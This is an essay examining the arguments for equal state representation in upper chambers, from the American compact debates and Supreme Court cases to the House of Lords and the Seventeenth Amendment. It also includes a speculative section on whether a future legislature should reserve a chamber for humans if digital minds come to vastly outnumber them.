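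South Carolina declared the federal tariff void in 1832, relying on the theories of John C. Calhoun, who became one of its senators that winter. In January 1833 Calhoun proposed resolutions that said the people of each state had "acceded" to a constitutional compact as a separate sovereign community, and that each could judge violations for itself. Daniel Webster of Massachusetts replied in the Senate. *Webster on the Constitution*, part of a dialogue that the Confederacy's former vice president Alexander Stephens wrote after the Civil War, reprints the resolutions and much of his reply.

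Webster stressed that the states had "ratified" a constitution and that none had written of "acceding" to one. A party that accedes to a league may later secede from it, he argued, but a people that has established a government can undo it only by revolution. Madison had called the Constitution a compact in 1788, however, and Jefferson had used "acceded" in 1798. Webster was more persuasive about consequences. If each state's own judgment were the only standard, as it would be under the compact theory, one state could justifiably leave because it thought an embargo unconstitutional, another because it objected to import duties, and a third because Congress had failed to impose those duties.

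Madison also rejected nullification, but he continued to call the Constitution a compact. In *Notes on Nullification*, which he began in 1834, he insisted that the right to interpose belonged to the states jointly, not to any single state. Under South Carolina's plan, a federal law would stay suspended in an objecting state unless three quarters of the states overruled it. Madison calculated that 7 of the 24 states could therefore prevail over the other 17. In his *Letter to Daniel Webster* of March 1833, he had already written that leaving the Union at will would violate "a faith solemnly pledged". He still accepted that people could resist intolerable oppression, which he regarded as revolution.

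Madison's version of the compact better protects a small state's equal vote, because it binds the large states to their promise for as long as it binds the small states to the Union. Calhoun held that each party may judge the agreement for itself, which would let a large state such as California decide whether the promise still binds it.

### The Supreme Court's two peoples

The Supreme Court has mostly favored the national theory. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Maryland's lawyers defended a tax on a federal bank partly by describing the Constitution as a compact between states. Chief Justice John Marshall answered that the people had met in their separate states because there was nowhere else to meet, and that the Constitution they adopted was still their own act, not that of the state governments. Justice Joseph Story, who published an influential treatise in 1833, wrote that members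 of Congress owe their offices to the whole people.

In *Texas v. White* (1869), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Texas was still a state that could sue after declaring secession. Its Confederate government had sold federal bonds belonging to the state, and a later government sued to get them back. Chief Justice Salmon Chase held that Texas had never left the Union, because the Constitution created "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". A state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the others.

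The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *U. S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton* (1995). Arkansas voters had amended their state constitution to keep long-serving members of Congress off the ballot, and the Court struck down the amendment five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the framers had created a direct link between the national government and the people of the United States. He reasoned that Arkansas could not claim a reserved power over elections to Congress because no such power had existed before the Constitution, and he quoted Story: "No state can say, that it has reserved, what it never possessed."

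Justice Clarence Thomas answered for the dissenters that the Constitution's authority comes from "the consent of the people of each individual State". He pointed out that the Constitution gives the American people no way to act as a single body. They elect Congress and choose presidential electors state by state, and their states ratify amendments. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the majority, thought that Americans have two political identities, one state and one national. He wrote that the framers had "split the atom of sovereignty". Both justices quoted Marshall's remark that no "political dreamer" would think of merging Americans into one mass. Thomas took it to mean that the people of each state remained a separate body, while Kennedy stressed Marshall's next point, that decisions made by the people in their states are still the acts of the people themselves.

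The New Republic compared Thomas's language to that of Calhoun and Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president. The comparison seems unfair, since Thomas took his main point from Madison's 1788 essay and claimed no right to nullify or secede. Neither side's theory settles whether states should have equal votes. Thomas identifies who gave consent in 1788, but he also accepts that the people of each state agreed to live under amendments they had voted against. If Stevens is right that senators serve the whole nation, a nation might still have good reasons to choose them by state, but it would need to explain them.

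### Testing the compact argument

Thirteen states can reasonably claim that they governed themselves before the Constitution existed. They had their own constitutions and legislatures, and they voted as equals in Congress throughout that period. Webster disputed even this claim, because the colonies had acted together since 1774 and had declared independence jointly, but allies can act jointly and remain separate bodies.

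The compact justification fails for most of the other 37 states. Congress had governed 31 of these as federal territories and had usually drawn their borders. Kentucky, Maine and West Virginia were once parts of other states. Vermont and Texas had been independent republics, and Hawaii a kingdom and then a republic before it became a territory. If Alder, Birch and Cedar set up a fourth unit on land they owned in common, the new unit would give up no independence by joining, so nobody could owe it an equal vote in exchange.

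The best reply is that a new member acquires the rights of membership, as a new partner does in a law firm. This fairly describes how Wyoming got its two senators, but it is a different argument from the original one. Wyoming's claim then rests on a promise made by the nation that created it, through a rule that Congress and the courts applied to new states. The delegates of 1787 could have reserved a higher status for the founding states, as Australia later did for its six original states. They rejected a proposal to limit the representation of new western states so that it would never exceed that of the original ones.

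The claim that every state could have refused also needs qualification. Fear that the union would collapse pushed the large states into accepting an equal Senate in 1787. In May 1790 the federal Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, and the state ratified within two weeks, by 34 votes to 32. But necessity does not usually cancel a promise. A buyer who accepts a "take it or leave it" offer still has to pay, and the large states could have kept the Articles or formed a smaller union. Rhode Island's case is closer to coercion, but it was a small state that was coerced, which hardly weakens its claim on the others. A compact explains the equal vote less well in Switzerland, where the cantons defeated in 1847 had little choice.

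Many people in the states had no part in the decision. In 1790 about 43 percent of South Carolina's inhabitants were slaves, and almost no women anywhere could vote. A compact theorist can correctly reply that no government of the time would pass a stricter test of consent, but that is also a reason not to rest too much on consent given in 1788.

Equal weight was a condition of joining for Delaware and New Jersey, but the three-fifths rule for counting slaves was also a condition for North Carolina. If such conditions bind permanently, the nation broke its promise when it ended the three-fifths rule after the Civil War. Few people now think it did. Compact theorists can answer that two parties cannot make a binding agreement to wrong a third, and that the three-fifths rule rewarded states for holding slaves. This seems right, but it means that a promise must pass a moral test before it binds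 anyone. Opponents of an equal Senate will then say that it wrongs the citizens of large states, and the argument will turn to results, as supporters of the national theory think it should.

Jefferson raised the hardest question about successors in a letter to Madison in September 1789. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living," he wrote, meaning that each generation may use the world but not tie up its future. Using tables of life expectancy, he estimated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and he concluded that constitutions and laws should expire after that time. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements from the dead and owe something in return, and that people who go on living under a constitution tacitly accept it. (Nine years later Jefferson was defending Kentucky's rights under a compact that should, by his own arithmetic,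 have had about a decade left.)

Madison's reply works well for debts and treaties, which bind states long after the signers have died. It works less well for a promise that has no end date and that only its beneficiaries can waive. Parties to a treaty can often withdraw, but *Texas v. White* held that states cannot leave the Union on their own. The terms have also become more unequal since 1790. Compact theorists can fairly say that everyone in 1787 expected populations to change, and that Congress chose to admit the new states that account for most of the increase. I think the agreement still creates a real presumption in favor of the original small states, but that presumption can give way if keeping the agreement does enough harm.

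### Why Alabama could not copy the Senate

Many American states once gave their counties equal or nearly equal seats in a state senate and defended this by pointing to Congress. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), by eight votes to one. The case came from Alabama, which had not redrawn its legislative districts for more than 60 years. One senator represented the 15,417 people of Lowndes County, while another represented a two-county district of 98,135. The legislature's proposed remedy would have given each of the 67 counties one senator. Jefferson County, which includes Birmingham, had about 41 times as many people as Lowndes but would have had the same weight.

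Chief Justice Earl Warren held that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection requires both houses of a state legislature to be apportioned by population. "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres," he wrote. He reasoned that a fair lower house would do little for citizens if a minority could block its bills in the upper one. Warren rejected the analogy to the federal Senate. The original constitutions of 36 states had based both houses wholly or mainly on population, and in 1787, the year of the Constitutional Convention, Congress had promised proportional representation in the legislatures of the Northwest Territory. The federal Senate arose from a compromise among formerly independent states, but counties had never been sovereign. States create counties for their own convenience and can change the counties' number, powers and borders.

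Warren conceded that almost three quarters of the American states had never been sovereign either, but said that this did not affect his conclusion. (His figure seems to count all 37 later states, including the three that had been independent.) Past sovereignty therefore cannot explain why Alaska, a federal territory until 1959, should be treated differently from a county. New York then had about 74 times as many people as Alaska, a wider ratio than the one between Jefferson and Lowndes counties, and Alaska's history before statehood was more like a county's than like Delaware's. Alaska does differ from an Alabama county in its present standing. Congress cannot abolish it or redraw its borders without its consent, and the Constitution guarantees its two senators. This is a good legal reason for treating them differently, but it gives no moral reason why Alaska should have that standing.

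The Supreme Court went further in *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly*, a Colorado case decided on the same day. A majority of voters in every Colorado county, including those that would lose voting weight, had approved a plan for an unequal state senate. The Court struck it down anyway, holding that a majority cannot vote away an individual's right to an equal vote. This is awkward for a national theorist who defends the federal Senate on the ground that one people chose it, because if the choice of a whole people were enough, Colorado's plan should have survived.

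### Reasons that need no compact

Calhoun's most original argument for a veto does not depend on a compact. It begins with taxes and appears in his *Disquisition on Government*, which was published after his death in 1850 and is reprinted in his *Union and Liberty*. Suppose that the invented federation taxes each of its ten million people $100 and spends the whole billion dollars in Alder. The tax is equal, but the eight million people of Alder gain $25 each while everyone in Birch and Cedar loses $100. Calhoun argues that any government divides a community into those who gain from public spending and those who pay for it, and that the majority will use its power to gain. Elections do not prevent this, since they only decide which group is the majority. Written limits do not prevent it either, because the majority will interpret them and does not need them for its own protection.

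Calhoun's remedy is to let each major interest vote separately and to require the consent of all. He calls this the *concurrent majority*, in contrast to the *numerical majority* of the whole community. *John C. Calhoun* (Rice, 1991) quotes him as saying that mutual vetoes would spread "kind feelings" between the factions, because each would need the others. Australia's experience in 1975, when the Senate held up the government's budget, gives some reason to doubt this.

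Calhoun's system protected slavery. He was a slaveholder, and he wanted a veto for the slave states above all. Enslaved people suffered more from government action than anyone else in those states, yet he gave them no veto. His defenders can say that a bad motive does not refute an argument, and that others have used the same device for better ends. Belgium, for example, requires a majority in each language group for certain important laws. But Calhoun's omission also exposes a weakness in the theory. Someone has to decide which interests count, and those most likely to be recognized are already organized and have a voice. Giving each group a veto also does not protect people from oppression by their own group.

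Madison objected in 1787 that the small states were not an endangered interest. The political scientist Robert Dahl made a similar objection in *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?* (2001), asking why people in small states need more protection than other minorities when they already have the same individual rights as everyone else and their own state governments. He also noted that between 1800 and 1860 the House passed eight antislavery measures and the Senate blocked all of them. Dahl considered unequal representation in the Senate a serious violation of political equality that had protected minorities mostly by accident, and often privileged ones. His objection leaves room for a minority veto, but anyone defending one must identify the minority, show that the majority threatens it, and explain why ordinary rights are not enough.

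Another common defense, which Madison also used, is that an equal Senate slows down hasty majorities. This may justify a second chamber, but it hardly justifies giving unequal states equal seats. Warren listed other ways to make two houses differ, such as longer terms, fewer members or larger districts, and a supermajority rule would also slow decisions. These measures would restrain the majority without giving one group of citizens more power than another to block it.

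The idea of equality among peoples better explains why the units themselves should count equally. Every country has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, although India has more than a hundred thousand times as many people as Nauru, and few people think this is unfair to Indians. A people with its own institutions and its own way of settling disputes loses something distinctive when a larger neighbor governs it, and its members may feel that loss even if each of them has an equal vote in the larger country. The argument is strongest when a union deals mainly with relations between its members, as the General Assembly does, and can rarely bind anyone. Wilson's complaint about "imaginary beings" is strongest against equal weight in a federal government, which taxes, imprisons and drafts individuals and so gives them a strong claim to count equally too.

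### When each justification holds

| Justification | What has to be true | A good fit | A poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | The unit governed itself, could decline to join, and accepted the union in return for equal weight | Australia's original states | Wyoming |
| National choice | One people chose the rule and can still change it | The two senators that Australia's parliament gives each territory | The equal votes guaranteed by Article V |
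| Protection | The units match a lasting minority that the majority threatens, and the veto does not shield abuses inside them | Belgium's language groups | The American slave states |
| Brake on majorities | Equal units add caution that a chamber based on population could not | No clear case | Chambers that fixed terms or supermajorities could replace |
| Equality among peoples | The units are distinct peoples, and the union mainly governs dealings between them | Countries in the UN General Assembly | North and South Dakota |

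The Australian states fit the compact argument better than the American ones do. They were self-governing colonies, although still under the British Crown, and their voters approved the constitution in referendums. New South Wales held out in 1898 until it got better terms, and New Zealand sent delegates to the 1891 convention but stayed out. But Western Australia could not withdraw its consent after joining. About two thirds of its voters chose to secede in 1933, and the British Parliament declined to act on the vote.

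These justifications also imply different rules for ending an equal vote. Under a compact, the equal vote is owed to each unit, so each must agree to give it up, however badly it works for everyone else. A nation that chose the equal vote for its own reasons can withdraw it when the results disappoint. Protection should last only as long as the danger, but this is difficult to arrange because the protected group has an incentive to say that the danger continues, while the majority has an incentive to say that it has passed.

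## Territories people can enter and kinds fixed at birth

A Californian who moves to Wyoming has about 67 times as much weight in the Senate as before, and nobody there can refuse the newcomer. After the 2008 election, Sightline Institute reported that Wyoming required new voters only to intend to make the state their main home, while Alaska also required 30 days' residence. The usual defenses of equal representation for states, such as the idea of a compact, put little emphasis on this freedom to move, but it affects how unfair the rule is because Americans' unequal weight depends on where they live, which they can change.

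The freedom to move between states could soften the inequality, since anyone may move to a favored state and nobody knows which state their grandchildren will live in. Newcomers also dilute the advantage. If a million Californians moved to Wyoming, its population would nearly triple and each resident's weight in the Senate would fall by almost two thirds. Outsiders cannot dilute a privilege this way if it passes only from parent to child.

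### How many people move, and why

In 2024, 7.16 million Americans, about 2.1 percent, lived in a different state than the year before, according to USAFacts' *What states are people moving to and from?* Newcomers from other states made up 4.4 percent of Wyoming's population, the highest share in any state, and 1 percent of California's. But Wyoming's newcomers numbered only about 26,000, or one American in 13,000. Everyone in a large state has the right to move to a small one, but if more than a small fraction of them did, the small state would no longer be small.

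The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *State Taxes Have a Minimal Impact on People's Interstate Moves* reports that 69 percent of Americans live in the state where they were born. It also reports that the share of Americans who move between states each year has fallen from about 3 percent in the 1980s to roughly 1.5 percent. Of those who moved in 2020, 68 percent gave work or family as the main reason. Even taxes, which affect a household far more directly than Senate seats do, have little influence on where people live. When California raised its tax rate on millionaires by three percentage points in 2012, it lost about 535 of its nearly 67,000 millionaire households.

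Many people are also reluctant to move for reasons other than expense. Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020), in *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, asked Americans how likely they would be to choose various hypothetical homes, and used the answers to estimate the non-financial cost of moving in dollars. This cost was $31,000 for the median person and above $100,000 for nearly a quarter of people. Among those who described themselves as rooted, it averaged 230 percent of a year's income. A fifth of people had no such cost or would have been glad to move.

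A bolder version of the mobility argument holds that people who move to California have waived their claim to more weight in the Senate. Diller (2016), in *Reorienting Home Rule*, rejects it because Senate representation ranks low among people's reasons for moving, and because political equality, like free speech, should not be waivable. His point about motives is weaker than it looks, since people who move accept many conditions that were not their reason for moving, such as local taxes. The waiver argument is less convincing for people who never moved. Someone born in Los Angeles who stays near family has chosen the family, and leaving would be a loss equivalent to a year's income or more.

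Some people move for political power. In 2001 Jason Sorens, then a graduate student, argued that libertarians were too scattered to win anything and should gather in one place, as The Nation (2026) recounts. He founded the Free State Project, which chose New Hampshire and by February 2016 had collected 20,000 pledges to move there. The Concord Monitor gives the organization's estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 people have moved. That is less than 1 percent of the state's population, though one of the movement's allies is now majority leader of the state's lower house. The project aimed to change the state government, and no comparable campaign has sent people to a small state to win its Senate seats. Such a campaign would not need many people, since Sightline puts the winning margin in Wyoming's 2006 Senate race at 77,500 votes, less than an eighth of the number of people who left California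 in 2024.

The right to move therefore does little to remedy unequal weight for an individual, but it does more over several generations. If 31 percent of each generation settled outside the state of their birth, only about a third of a person's great-grandchildren would come from a line that had never left. Anyone designing a senate for the distant future would know little about which states their descendants would live in, and some of the delegates made this argument in 1787.

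### A fixed share for the founding states

The closest American precedent for a fixed human share is the Convention's debate over guaranteeing the founding states a share of power that later growth could not reduce. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania raised the idea on July 5, in the debate the Quill Project reproduces. He expected new western states to outvote the Atlantic ones. Westerners would know less of the public interest, he said, and would start wars lightly because the maritime states would carry most of the burden. He proposed "irrevocably fixing" the number of representatives for each Atlantic state and each new one, which he thought fair because western settlers would know the conditions before they took possession of their land.

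George Mason of Virginia replied that new states, if they joined at all, should face "no unfavorable discriminations", and Edmund Randolph agreed. Mason called the reasons obvious and did not give them then, but on July 11 he argued that westerners would have the same pride as easterners and would either refuse to join a union that ranked them lower or soon revolt against it. In HistoryCentral's text of the debate, a supporter of regular censuses added that Congress had already pledged "the public faith" to admit new states on equal terms.

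Earlier on July 5, Morris had mocked the small states' attachment to their equal vote by asking who could say whether he, let alone his children, would live in this or that state the next year. That argument applied equally to his own wish to keep the Atlantic states ahead of the west.

Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts returned to the subject on July 14, two days before the final vote on the Senate. He was willing to admit western states on liberal terms but not to put the existing states "into their hands", because westerners would abuse power as all men do. He moved that representatives from new states should never outnumber those from the original states in the first house, where seats followed population. Roger Sherman of Connecticut thought new states would probably never outnumber the old ones, though 37 have since joined the original 13. His stronger argument was that the delegates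 were providing for their children and grandchildren, who were as likely to live in the new states as in the old, and that this alone was reason to treat the states alike. Gerry answered, in the Quill Project record, that some children would stay behind and need protection from those who left, and that foreigners were also settling in the west.

The motion lost five states to four, with Pennsylvania divided. Massachusetts, Delaware, Maryland and Sherman's own Connecticut voted for it. Morris had some success on August 29, when the delegates voted nine to two to strike the promise of equal terms for new states from the draft, as Madison recorded.

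Gerry's cap would have had a moderate effect. The thirteen original states now elect 128 of the 435 members of the House, about 29 percent. Raising their share to half would give each of their residents about 2.4 times the weight of someone elsewhere. By comparison, in a chamber split evenly between 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds, each human would have 100 times the weight of each digital mind.

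### When the newcomers are not your grandchildren

Morris's argument depends on settlers knowing the terms before they go west and being free to stay in Philadelphia. It is weaker for children born in the west, although they could move east. A digital mind cannot refuse the terms before it exists, and afterward it may have no way to become a biological human. Announcing the rule early would tell the makers of digital minds that creating voters will not win them the human chamber. That may be a good reason to announce it, but it doesn't mean that the minds who have to live under the rule have consented to it.

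Asking AIs after their creation whether they accept a lesser vote would not settle much either. Bostrom and Shulman propose that an AI able to judge its own creation should be made and treated so that it is likely to approve of having been created, but they warn that a designer can engineer consent. An AI built to accept a lesser vote would agree to one, but it could also have been built to accept no vote at all.

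Sherman's argument required very little altruism from the delegates, since a rule that harmed westerners would probably harm the delegates' own families. It loses the most force if the later population consists of AI systems that companies have trained, because humans have no grandchildren among them and so lack this reason to be fair. Gerry's reply becomes stronger, because all of our descendants would be among those left behind and all the newcomers would be strangers. This makes a guaranteed share more useful to humans without weakening the newcomers' claim. Self-interest doesn't restrain people who write a rule that burdens only strangers, so such a rule needs a better justification than one that might burden their own families.

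Mason's warning about pride and revolt would apply, regardless of kinship, to any population that can resent a lower rank and has the power to act on that resentment. A population of 800 billion minds might have a great deal of power.

### Assemblies of estates

Many European assemblies once gave equal weight to *estates*, legally defined ranks such as the clergy, the nobility and the commoners. France's Estates General had three estates, and by custom each had one vote. The Third Estate was everyone outside the clergy and the nobility. When Louis XVI called the assembly to meet in 1789, for the first time in 175 years, a dispute broke out over whether to keep one vote per estate or give each deputy a vote.

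The priest Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès estimated in *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789) that the two privileged orders had fewer than 200,000 members in a country of 25 or 26 million. Voting by order would therefore have given less than 1 percent of the people two of the three votes. Humans would also be about 1 percent of the hypothetical world above, and a human chamber would give them one of the two houses.

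The royal council had let the Third Estate elect about 600 of the roughly 1,200 deputies, but it left the voting rule open. The extra deputies would make no difference if the assembly voted by order. If it voted by head, the Third Estate would need only a few allies, and many parish priests sympathized with it. Defenders of voting by order said each order needed a veto to protect its rights from the other two. In December 1788, several princes of the royal family suggested that the clergy and nobles might give up their tax privileges if the Third Estate stopped attacking their other rights, so the princes evidently valued the veto more than the money. After six weeks of deadlock, the Third Estate's deputies declared themselves the National Assembly on June 17, 1789, and ten days later the king told the other orders to join them.

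People could sometimes leave the order they were born into. A commoner could become a priest, and priests, who could not marry, had no legitimate heirs to inherit the rank. The crown also sold several thousand offices that made the buyer or his descendants noble. But only a few rich families bought their way in, and the other 25 million people had no reason to expect noble grandchildren, so nobody could have defended the nobles' vote the way Sherman defended equal terms for the west.

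The same revolutionaries accepted some equal representation for territories. Their constitution of 1791 gave each of the 83 new departments three seats for its territory, except Paris, which got one, and distributed the remaining two thirds of the seats by population and taxes. The departments were similar in area and people could move freely between them, which probably made the territorial seats much easier to accept than a noble veto.

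Sweden kept four estates until 1866: nobles, clergy, burghers and landowning peasants. Each estate had one vote, and a change to the constitution needed the consent of all four. Each noble family had one seat, held by its head, however many members it had. People who shared one vote with their duplicates would be in much the same position as the members of such a family.

During the nineteenth century, Sweden had a growing number of officials, engineers and manufacturers without noble birth, and many had no estate to represent them. Parliament added some unrepresented groups to existing estates, putting university teachers with the clergy and owners of ironworks with the burghers, but others remained outside. In December 1865 the nobles voted by 361 to 294 for a reform that replaced the estates with two elected chambers. Wealth then did much to decide who held power, as birth had before.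 Only men with large properties or incomes could sit in the upper chamber, and richer taxpayers had more votes in elections for the local councils that chose its members. A Swede could enter this elite by making a fortune, but few had much chance of doing so.

### Who would count as human

A human chamber needs a list of voters, and someone has to decide hard cases. Officials might ask whether a person was born a biological human, thinks mainly with a biological brain, or has human parents, but these tests would soon give different answers for the same person.

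| Case | Born a biological human | Mainly a biological brain | Human parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person whose thinking is mostly digital | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emulated human | Yes, if still the same person | No | Yes, if still the same person |
| Digital child of human parents | No | No | Yes |
| AI system trained by a company | No | No | No |

Bostrom and Shulman think that a person can survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. If they are right, striking emulated people from the list takes the vote from existing voters because of what their brains now run on. But if they stay on the list and their copies can vote too, one voter could become a million. It is probably best to let each person who was once on the list keep one vote, shared with any copies. If all 8 billion humans became emulations, the list would still have 8 billion votes. It would also slowly fill with people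 who never die, unless votes lapse after a fixed term.

Of all digital minds, an emulated person most closely resembles Morris's western settler, because people can read the terms before deciding whether to be emulated. The possibility of emulation also revives Sherman's argument, because humans who expect their children to become digital have a selfish reason to treat digital minds fairly.

People whose thinking is partly digital are harder to classify, because the change may happen in small steps. Someone might start with an implant that repairs a damaged memory and later add others that help with language or planning. A brain test would need a limit on the percentage of a person's thinking that could be digital, and election officials would have to measure it. If the limit were 50 percent, a voter at 49 percent would keep the vote and one at 51 percent would lose it, with no noticeable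 difference between them. People who needed an implant for medical reasons might refuse it to stay on the list. The simplest solution is to classify people only by how they were born, but then someone who has replaced every neuron would still count as a biological human.

A digital child could be a mind that two people design from their own traits and raise from infancy. Its parents may love it as they would any child, and Sherman's point about posterity would apply to it directly. A parentage test would let it vote, but would also admit as many such children as people chose to declare. Courts would then have to distinguish children raised in families from mass-produced minds. Allowing each couple only as many voting digital children as people usually raise would limit the number of digital voters, but it would leave a third or fourth sibling without a vote through no fault of their own.

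Digital minds may not form a single group either. An emulated schoolteacher would share memories, a language and a family with biological humans, and might have almost nothing in common with a system that manages a power grid and has no concept of an individual life. Classing both as digital repeats what France did when it put bankers and farm laborers together in the Third Estate because they were neither priests nor nobles. Such a mixed population might never vote as a bloc, in which case humans would have less need of a veto. But exclusion gave the bankers and laborers of 1789 a common cause, and a human chamber could give digital minds one too, even if they agreed on little else.

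Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Each of the three tests also conflicts with one of these two principles, because a brain test sorts minds by material and a test of birth or parentage sorts them by origin. This does not rule the tests out, since Bostrom and Shulman still accept that mass-made copies might get less political power. But none of the tests measures copying, so they would exclude even a digital mind that never copies itself.

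### Rules of entry

A caste is a rank that people hold from birth and can neither enter nor leave. Bostrom and Shulman worry that digital minds could become a subordinate caste. A chamber closed to digital minds would not by itself make them one if they had full civil rights and controlled the other house, but it would still fix part of their political standing at birth. Opening the chamber to every digital mind that applied would end this inequality, but it would also remove humans' protection, because humans would then be 1 percent of the voters in both houses.

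Federations rarely face this choice because moving is slow and expensive. A human chamber could also slow entry by limiting the number of new digital voters each year and choosing them by lottery. If the chamber began with 8 billion human voters, the number of humans stayed constant, and the electorate grew by at most 1 percent a year, humans would remain a majority for about 70 years. They would remain one for almost 700 years at 0.1 percent, and for about 16 at 4.4 percent, the rate at which newcomers reached Wyoming. In its first year, the 1 percent limit would admit one digital mind in 10,000, a slightly higher chance than an American had of moving to Wyoming in 2024. However, Americans can also choose other small states, and they can move without winning a lottery.

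Membership could instead work as it did for the French clergy, who joined their order by accepting a way of life that kept them from passing on the rank. The chamber could belong to anyone who lives as a single mind, makes no copies and runs no faster than a human brain. Humans who duplicated themselves would leave it, and digital minds that accepted the conditions could apply. Membership would then depend on copying, which causes the problem, rather than on a mind's material or origin. This would require inspections inside computers, but Bostrom and Shulman expect a digital society to need those anyway to prevent abuse.

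These conditions would not stop a company from building a billion different minds that were all content to remain single. If 1 percent of the 800 billion digital minds qualified, they would immediately equal the human voters in number. The conditions would therefore need a yearly limit on how many minds could qualify, and perhaps a waiting period as long as a human childhood.

With both in place, the chamber would keep its half of the legislature no matter how many digital minds existed, and no one's birth would permanently exclude them from it. But its voters would change, and after enough generations most of them might not be human. People who want to protect single, slow-growing minds from being outvoted by copies could accept this, but anyone who wants to reserve power for biological humans would have to reject it and defend a political rank based on birth.

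## How protected upper chambers lose power

An upper chamber can lose power even if its membership never changes. In 1909 the British House of Lords could reject any bill. Forty years later it could only delay most bills for about a year, although Parliament had not removed any lords. Other upper chambers have become accountable to different voters, agreed to their own abolition, or stopped using powers they still legally hold.

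### From a veto to a delay in the House of Lords

In 1909 most members of Britain's House of Lords had inherited their seats, and the Conservatives had a large permanent majority there. The Liberal government's budget that year proposed higher taxes on land and high incomes to pay for pensions and battleships. By custom the Lords left budgets alone, but on November 30 they rejected this one by 350 votes to 75.

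The Liberals called an election in January 1910 and stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords then passed the budget. By then the government wanted to end the veto, which also required the Lords' consent. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, could get that consent by adding Liberal lords, because the monarch appoints new lords on the government's advice and no law limits their number. George V privately promised to appoint enough Liberals to outvote the Conservatives if the government won another election, which it did in December. In August 1911 the Lords consented by 131 votes to 114, as the Hansard Society's *Two houses go to war* recounts.

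That majority included 37 Conservatives. They seem to have preferred a weaker chamber that their party still controlled to one with a full veto and several hundred new Liberals.

The Parliament Act of 1911 let the House of Commons pass bills without the Lords' consent after a delay, and a second act in 1949 shortened the delay.

| Kind of bill | Before 1911 | Under the 1911 Act | Since 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
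| Money bill | Lords could reject it | One month | One month |
| Most other public bills | Lords could reject them | Two years, over three sessions | One year, over two sessions |
| Bill to prolong a Parliament beyond its legal limit | Lords could reject it | Lords can still reject it | Lords can still reject it |

The power to delay a bill works much like a veto near the end of a Parliament, because an election may produce a new majority before the delay runs out. Under the 1911 Act, the Lords' two-year delay had this effect in the last two years of a term of at most five. The Labour government of 1945 expected the Lords to reject the bill it planned late in its term to nationalize the iron and steel industry, so it proposed to halve the delay.

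In 1948, party leaders tried to agree on how long the Lords could delay a bill. According to the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005), the Conservatives wanted at least 12 months from a bill's final vote in the Commons, while Labour would accept nine months from that vote or a year from the bill's first main debate, whichever was longer. They were at most three months apart, but Labour thought the delay should give the Commons a chance to reconsider, while the Conservatives wanted it to give voters time to form an opinion. The talks failed, and the Lords rejected the Parliament Bill three times. It became law without their consent in December 1949, under the 1911 Act.

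The lawyer William Wade objected that the 1911 Act had only delegated a power to the Commons and the monarch, and that a delegate cannot enlarge its own powers. Other lawyers thought Parliament had created a second way of making laws. Supporters of fox hunting later challenged a ban that the Commons had passed under the 1949 Act, and in 2005 nine judges of Britain's highest court upheld that Act.

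The case raised the same problem as repealing the equal suffrage clause and then reapportioning the American Senate. The Commons cannot use its override of the Lords to prolong a Parliament past five years. But it might use the override once to delete that exception, and again to prolong the Parliament. Several judges said in passing that this would be unlawful, though the senior judge, Lord Bingham, disagreed.

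By 2019 the Commons had forced only seven bills into law this way, and had never needed to do so for a money bill, according to *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019). The low number understates the effect of the acts, because the Lords usually back down when the Commons insists. The Lords still persuade governments to accept many amendments. According to the Institute for Government, the reasoning is that the Lords can ask the Commons to think again, but the elected house gets its way in the end.

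### The Seventeenth Amendment

The Constitution originally had state legislatures choose US senators, which Madison thought would secure the authority of the state governments. In 1913 the Seventeenth Amendment gave that choice to each state's voters. The equal suffrage clause did not require every state's consent to this change, because each state kept two senators.

State legislatures were among the strongest supporters of direct Senate elections, which took away their power to choose senators. Schleicher and Zywicki, in *The Seventeenth Amendment*, count 31 that passed resolutions in favor between 1890 and 1905. One reason was that federal law required a majority of the legislators to agree on a candidate, and some legislatures deadlocked. Delaware, which had insisted on an equal vote in 1787, had no senators from 1901 to 1903.

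Corruption was another reason. Schiller and Stewart (2013) report in *The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment* that two mine owners fighting over a Montana seat in 1899 spent more than $1 million between them, about $28 million in 2012 dollars. Candidates in these contests spent some of their money bribing legislators.

These two reasons better explain why voters wanted the change than why legislators did. Schleicher (2014), in *The Seventeenth Amendment and Federalism in an Age of National Political Parties*, argues that having legislatures choose senators had ruined state elections. In 1858, for example, people in Illinois voted for state legislators mainly to decide between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, neither of whom was on the ballot. A legislator who wanted people to vote based on state issues, such as schools or roads, had a good reason to give up the choice of senators.

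The Senate resisted direct elections for about two decades. The House approved them repeatedly from 1893, but the Senate at first refused even to vote. By 1908, however, twenty-eight states held Senate primaries or asked legislative candidates to pledge to support the winner of a popular vote, so many senators already owed their seats to voters. States also applied for a constitutional convention, which might have proposed other changes that senators liked even less. Congress acted as the number of applications approached the required two thirds of states, according to the National Archives' *17th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*.

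Researchers disagree about how much the 17th Amendment changed senators' behavior. In *Agency Problems and Electoral Institutions* (2006), Gailmard and Jenkins expected voters to pull senators closer to public opinion but to monitor them less closely than professional politicians had. Using votes from presidential election years between 1872 and 2004, they found that senators from moderate states became less extreme and that two senators from the same state voted less alike. *Agency Problems, the 17th Amendment, and Representation in the Senate* (2009) adds that the House, whose elections had not changed, showed no similar shift.

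In *The direct election of senators and the emergence of the modern presidency*, Gray, Jenkins and Potter (2020) examined 32 Senate votes between 1877 and 1915 on how much discretion presidents should have over tariffs and treaties. Their analysis used the fact that states adopted primaries at different times. Senators who faced a primary were about 25 percentage points more likely to favor the president than the same senators were when they answered only to legislators. The estimate depends on only 26 senators who voted under both systems, and its margin of error runs from about 3 to 47 points. If the effect is real, direct election made the Senate less willing to use one of its main powers.

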